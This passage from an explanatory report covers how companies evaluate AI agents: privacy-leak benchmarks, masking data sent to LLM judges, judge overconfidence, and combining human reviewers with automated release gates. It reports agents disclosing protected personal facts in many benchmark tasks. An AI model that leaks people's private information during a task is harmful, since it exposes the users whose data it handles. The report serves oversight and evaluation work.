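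The nine models disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often but passed on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed, while GPT-5 passed on 93% and leaked something in 27.8% of tasks. Across models and types of recipient, agents that conveyed more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.40). Deciding which agents to release by task success alone could therefore favour those that leak more.

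The judge agreed with three human annotators 83%, 91% and 83% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (84% to 86%). In 38 of 43 disagreements, the annotators saw a disclosure that the judge had missed, so Fu and colleagues treat their leak rates as a lower bound. They expect the true rates to be modestly higher, but the difference could be substantial. The 43 disagreements apparently combine all three annotators' labels for the same 100 facts. If so, the annotators found disclosures about 11 percentage points more often than the judge did, a large gap given that the models' measured leak rates for single facts ranged from 6% to 27%.

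Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, AgentCIScope, with 936 tasks in working versions of applications such as email, calendars and travel booking. For each task, the judge receives a list of protected facts and the people who must not get them. It must name any leaked fact, where it went and the step at which the agent sent it. On 50 tasks, the judge matched human labels on whether anything had leaked in 92% of cases (kappa 0.83), and on individual facts in 95.5%. Guo and colleagues attribute this agreement partly to the explicit list, which fits the earlier finding that judges do well when they know exactly what to look for. However, all 50 runs came from one agent, and the 95% interval for the 92% figure is 81% to 97%.

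The 12 agents leaked something in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tempted agents to include too much and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Comparing repeated runs is more useful. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code software leaked on the first attempt in 32.5% of tasks, and at least once in five attempts in 46.0%. A company that runs each privacy test once will miss some tasks on which its agent sometimes leaks.

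Both tests use invented records, so they don't expose real customers' data. With real records, the privacy test would send the judge's provider the data that the company wants to protect. This would happen even if the agent disclosed nothing, because its trajectory contains the private facts it read and the judge needs a list of them.

### Redaction and what the judge loses

Masking removes private details before the trajectory leaves the company's systems. LangChain and Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* both describe ways to do this, and LangSmith customers can also choose not to record certain requests. According to Langfuse, a company that knows which field contains the passport number can blank just that field. Otherwise, it can search all the text for patterns that look like email addresses or card numbers, which Langfuse calls a coarse method.

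Patterns work best for details with a fixed format, and those may not be the main problem. In AgentCIScope, agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time on average, but booking details 76.5% and personal preferences 84.7%. A pattern for card numbers won't remove a sentence about why somebody is travelling to a clinic. Fixed code that searches an agent's outgoing messages for leaks has the same weakness.

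Masking can also remove evidence. If it blanks every date, the judge can't apply the 24-hour rule. Consistent substitutes avoid some of this loss. Software can shift all the dates in a run by the same number of days and replace a booking number with the same invented one each time. The judge can still tell how long the customer waited and whether the agent opened the right booking. But shifted dates could cause the judge to misapply a rule about public holidays, and a substitute that looks wrong could lead it to mark down a correct run.

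There seems to be no published measurement of how much masking lowers a judge's accuracy on agents' runs. A company can measure this by having the judge grade the same labelled runs with and without masking, using invented customers if necessary. If masking made eight correct verdicts wrong and two wrong verdicts correct out of 200, accuracy would fall by three percentage points. But if masking had no effect on accuracy, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the company would need more runs to be sure that masking caused the drop.

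### Other ways to share less

Synthetic cases need no customer data unless someone makes them by lightly rewriting real conversations. They can also be convincing; office workers rated the scenarios in CI-Work 4.88 out of 5 for plausibility on average. But plausible cases aren't necessarily common, and simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones. Synthetic cases also can't show how the agent treated the real customers it has already served.

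Running an open-weight judge on the company's own servers avoids sending trajectories to model providers. How much accuracy this loses depends on the task. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a small open model nearly matched the leading commercial judges when no judge was given the correct answer. In the phone-agent study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, an open model was as accurate overall as GPT-5.2, but its passes were wrong about three times as often, which matters a good deal for a release gate.

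A company that runs the judge or the monitoring platform in-house also takes over its security. LangChain fixed the account-takeover flaw on its own service by 15 December 2025, but released the patch for self-hosted installations on 20 December, and customers then had to install it. The company's own employees can still read the runs, so it has to restrict access to them as carefully as access to the booking database.

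Short retention limits the damage from a breach or a court order. Google lets customers cut retention of their own logs to seven days, and Langfuse allows as few as three on some paid plans. But after the logs are deleted, the team can't re-examine a refund when the customer complains two months later, or regrade old runs to see whether a new judge is stricter. A team could keep a small, masked set of runs for comparing judges and delete everything else, as long as it sets an expiry date for that set.

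Sending the judge fewer runs often takes less work than protecting the data in all of them. If an agent handles 20,000 refund requests a month, a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate a pass rate near 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The judge then doesn't need to see data from the other 19,000 requests. Sampling can measure the agent's overall performance, but it won't catch every mistaken refund.

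Fixed checks can cover all 20,000 without a model. Code inside the airline's systems can compare each refund with the fare and booking time, and report only a pass or a fail. If a judge still has to assess the agent's explanation, the code can remove the name from the reply and send it to the judge with three facts: the fare was basic economy, it was booked 72 hours ago, and the customer cancelled. Somebody has to write the rule and decide in advance which facts matter, and the judge will miss any problem that depends on a fact left out, such as a promise in an earlier message that the airline would make an exception.

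## How human review is combined with automated grading

Few teams rely on automated grading alone. Most have people review the cases the grader can't settle and check a sample of those it can. This assumes that people are more reliable than the grader, which isn't always true.

### What working teams report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Only 86 survey respondents had an agent in production or in a pilot, and 31 of them answered the question about evaluation. Of those 31, 74% used human review (23 people, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 86%), 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Many survey respondents also came from the researchers' own professional networks.

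"Human review" here means either experts grading runs to measure the agent's quality or a person approving an action before it takes effect. For example, one agent recommends repairs to live systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out.

Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of its output. In the survey, about 12 of the 16 respondents with a judge also used human review (39% of all respondents). Pan and colleagues found that most of the interviewed teams had no fast automatic signal of success. For instance, a team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed.

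### Dividing the work, step by step

In two of the interviewed teams, including the insurance one, a judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. An airline could build a fuller version of this arrangement around its refund agent:

1. Before any payment, code checks the fare, the time of booking and who cancelled. It blocks refunds that the policy forbids.
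2. After the conversation, a judge grades what the code can't, such as whether the agent gave the right reason for refusing.
3. Experts review the runs the judge is unsure about.
4. Experts also review a random sample of the runs the judge confidently passed.
5. The team turns each confirmed failure into a test for later versions of the agent.

*AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, calls the first step a guardrail. It has to be fast and rarely wrong, because a false alarm denies a customer a refund they are owed. The second step, a judge that grades finished runs, can take longer but can't stop a payment. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, divides the scoring in a similar way. Code checks protected actions, and an LLM judge assesses natural-language results. Two people then audit a sample of the judge's verdicts,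 and a third settles disagreements.

The last step makes the tests harder over time, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. It also makes them more expensive. Husain and Shankar suggest running a costly test less often, or retiring it, once every version passes, unless the failure it guards against would be serious.

### Finding confident false passes

Suppose the airline handles 20,000 refund requests a month. The judge passes 19,000 runs with high confidence, fails 400 with high confidence and grades the other 600 with low confidence. If experts review only the 600, they will miss every failed run that the judge passed with high confidence.

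Suppose the team also reads 300 of the confident passes, chosen at random, and finds six failures. That 2% rate suggests about 380 failures among the 19,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 820. Reading the 300 runs takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The team can use the same labels to correct the judge's average score.

Model judges often report high confidence in wrong verdicts. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and state their confidence. On two benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident in 41% and 25% of its wrong verdicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%. Experts who reviewed only verdicts below 90% confidence would have missed all of these errors. JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was this confident in only 21% and 12% of its wrong verdicts, but it made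 about three times as many errors as GPT-6 Astra on the harder benchmark. Confidence may be a better or worse guide to errors in judging agents' runs, which are longer and contain more evidence.

A second model is a poor substitute for the random human check because it can repeat the first model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of JEV's most confident errors in grading with rubrics. Other LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their usual grading.

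Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one in 1,000 confident passes contains a particular fault, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including an example. Teams can search for such faults directly, for example by reading unusually long runs or those with repeated tool calls. Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random runs in every batch, because a targeted search favours problems the team already knows about.

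### How much people disagree

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), two people and an LLM judge assessed the same 60 responses from a marketing-analytics agent. They did not see the verdicts of the automated release gate, which had failed 20 of the responses and passed 40.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first person | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Judge and second person | 73.3% | 0.149 |
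| First and second person | 83.3% | 0.359 |

A team would have considered the judge moderately reliable if it had used only the first reviewer, and little better than chance if it had used only the second. Measured by kappa, the first reviewer agreed more closely with the judge than with the second reviewer.

The published figures imply that the first person rejected 12 responses and the second rejected six, but both rejected only four of the same responses. The judge rejected 16, including eight of the first person's 12 and three of the second person's six. With so few rejections, changing a couple of decisions would change the kappas considerably. But the result shows that a judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on which person a team asks.

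Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to give one expert the final say on quality. This avoids long arguments and makes the standard consistent. It also hides disagreement, so a company might still have a second expert label a small sample independently. Where the two experts' labels differ, the team can look for the part of the rubric that caused the difference, rewrite it and relabel the affected runs.

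Some human labeling errors are accidental. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator pressed the wrong key for three of 60 agent runs. Correcting these three labels raised agreement between the annotator and an automated grader from a kappa of 0.791 to 0.921.

### When reviewers agree but are wrong

High agreement doesn't guarantee that reviewers are measuring the right thing. In *GAUGE*, three people independently rated how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (like kappa, alpha allows for chance). But the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as its failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%).

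Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness were no better as a guide to success. A company that validated its judge against ratings like these could get a judge whose scores match people's but that can't detect failed refunds. Reviewers need to see the result in the database as well as the conversation.

### Criteria that change during review

People often work out what they want from an agent only after reading some of its runs. Husain and Shankar call this criteria drift. Their example is a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as the company's policy requires. A reviewer might notice how frustrating customers find this process only after reading several conversations.

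A judge can look worse than it is if the reviewer changes the grading criteria partway through labeling. Suppose a reviewer labels 80 refund conversations, then decides that a good refusal must also mention travel insurance, and applies the new rule to the next 120. A judge given the new rule will disagree with some of the first 80 labels even if it applies the rule perfectly. The reviewer has to relabel those 80 conversations for the comparison to be valid.

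A reviewer with a checklist may look only for the faults on it, so Husain and Shankar recommend writing open-ended notes on real runs before drafting a detailed rubric. However, the early notes can't be used to test the automated judge until somebody applies the finished criteria to them.

### People and a judge together at Meta

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An LLM judge and a reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. If they agree, their label stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then makes the final decision.

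For one agent, the judge alone identified whether the agent had completed the task with 75.6% accuracy, people alone with 67.9%, and the combined process with 82.1%. Luo and Gao had no confidence intervals for these figures. The percentages they report fit a sample of 78 conversations, in which the agent completed the task 26 times:

| Who graded | Accuracy | Completed tasks passed (of 26) | Failed tasks passed (of 52) |
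|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75.6% | 14 | 7 |
| People alone | 67.9% | 19 | 18 |
| Both | 82.1% | 20 | 8 |

If the sample was this small, the combined process got only five more conversations right than the judge did, which could easily be chance. The combined process also did better for a second agent, scoring 81.7% while the judge and people each scored 75.0%.

The combined process made far fewer false passes than people alone. It recognised more successful runs than the judge alone, but made one more false pass. In this sample, a company that added reviewers mainly to stop bad runs from passing would therefore have gained nothing over using the judge alone.

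People alone did barely better than calling every conversation a failure, which would have been right 66.7% of the time. But the task was difficult because the correct answer depended on each business's catalogue and procedures. The combined process can't correct errors that the judge and the first reviewer both make, because it escalates only their disagreements.

Regular audits seem to have helped both the automated judge and the human reviewers. Auditors subtracted the share of sound conversations the judge wrongly flagged from the share of real faults it flagged. At the first audit, the difference for faults in the agent's own abilities was −0.022, so the judge's flags were no better than chance, although it had been in use for over a year. By the final audit, the difference had risen to 0.550. Meta traced each disagreement to a wrong label, an unclear guideline or a faulty judge, and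 fixed whichever was responsible. It also slipped conversations with known answers into reviewers' queues, and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on regular tests. Because Meta made all these changes over the same period, nobody can tell which of them worked.

### Deference and fatigue

Showing reviewers the automated judge's verdict saves time but can influence their own. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in aviation, medicine and the military in which people often accepted automated advice without checking it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this to how people divide limited attention.

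Showing reviewers an automated judge's verdicts could make them miss many of its errors. Suppose the judge passes 20 failed runs, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdicts would catch 16 of them. A reviewer who sees the verdicts and accepts half of them unchecked would catch only about eight.

The judge's written reasons may not help reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites studies in which explanations made people more confident in automated advice without improving their decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways for people to oversee an AI system that is usually right, and also found it hard to help them once they had seen the system's answer. Meta avoids this at the first stage by hiding the judge's verdict. The stronger reviewer sees the verdict, so deference to the judge could still affect the disputed cases.

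Fatigue adds to the problem when failures are rare. If 2% of runs in a queue have failed, a reviewer reads about 49 good ones for each bad one and is tempted to skim. None of these studies measured how much accuracy falls over a working day. A team can measure this by comparing how often reviewers catch planted failures early and late in a shift.

### The case for releasing on scores alone

The main arguments for a release gate without human approval are speed and volume. Maiorano's gate ran on every change merged into the main version of the agent's code, and a typical run took just under seven minutes. Its largest test set had 133 cases, which would take a person about 11 hours to read at five minutes each. A team that releases several times a week can't read that many cases for every version.

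The gate also caught faults that ordinary software tests had missed. It promoted 36 of 38 test builds and rejected the other two because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Without the check on sources, the gate would have promoted both.

Human approval can also be weaker than it sounds. A manager who approves a release after looking at a page of automated scores has the same blind spots as the grader. Even careful reviewers wrongly pass many results, as Meta's did. Perhaps for these reasons, many of the companies in VentureBeat's surveys already allowed some unreviewed releases or were working towards allowing them.

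### The case for human approval

The number of false passes is an argument against fully automatic release. In GAUGE, a judge that saw the tool calls and assessed policy compliance did much better than people's satisfaction ratings, but 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Maiorano's judge rejected nine of 40 cases that the release gate had passed, citing faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features. Some of these rejections may have been wrong, but the gate's checks weren't designed to find such faults.

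Automated gates are also least reliable when two agents perform similarly, which is the comparison teams make most often. When two agents' true success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, GAUGE's main judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% of pairs that were further apart. An automated gate can therefore detect a badly broken version quite reliably, but it may often choose wrongly between the current version and a slightly different one.

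Human reviewers may be no better than an automated grader at choosing between two agents that perform similarly. People who read a few dozen conversations would have too small a sample to detect a difference of a few points, and they might favour the more pleasant agent. State checks or an A/B test are better suited to close comparisons. People are more useful for noticing faults that no test covers and for deciding whether a known fault is acceptable.

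Maiorano's gate has a third verdict, "hold", which sends a borderline build to engineers. None of the 38 builds received that verdict, so the study can't show whether human review improves borderline decisions.

### How risk and reversibility change the answer

Approving a new version of an agent and approving a single action by that agent are separate decisions. An airline can withdraw a faulty version within minutes, but it may be unable to restore a cancelled booking if it has already resold the seats. A company might therefore release new versions automatically and still require a person to approve certain actions.

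A simple calculation shows which ones. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong despite passing the automated checks, d the share of such mistakes a reviewer catches, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of a review. Ignoring delays and false alarms, human approval pays for itself when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and each review takes five minutes and costs $2.50:

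| Action | Loss from a mistake | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|
| Change a seat | $10 | $0.14 |
| Pay a refund | $200 | $2.80 |
| Cancel a family's long-haul booking | $3,000 | $42.00 |

Reviewing cancellations is clearly worthwhile, reviewing seat changes would waste money, and reviewing refunds is borderline. If the airline can recover half the money it refunds by mistake, the saving from reviewing refunds falls to $1.40, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing refunds also stops being worthwhile if reviewers defer to the judge and catch only 35% of mistakes, but reviewing cancellations would still make sense.

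The calculation is less useful for rare disasters, because nobody knows p well enough. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 60 mistakes for an airline with 20,000 requests a month. Stricter thresholds also require more testing. Maiorano suggests raising the required safety pass rate from 95% to at least 99% for medical uses. To be 95% confident that an agent meets the 99% threshold, a team would need about 300 runs without a failure.

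Limiting what an agent can do is often easier than proving that it won't make a serious mistake. Six of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in sandboxed or simulated environments. Some agents that deal with outside customers need human approval at critical steps. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These limits make the agent less useful. For example, an airline agent that can't cancel bookings leaves that work to staff. But a faulty agent that passes the automated tests can then do much less harm, so the company can rely more on automated scores when it releases a new version.
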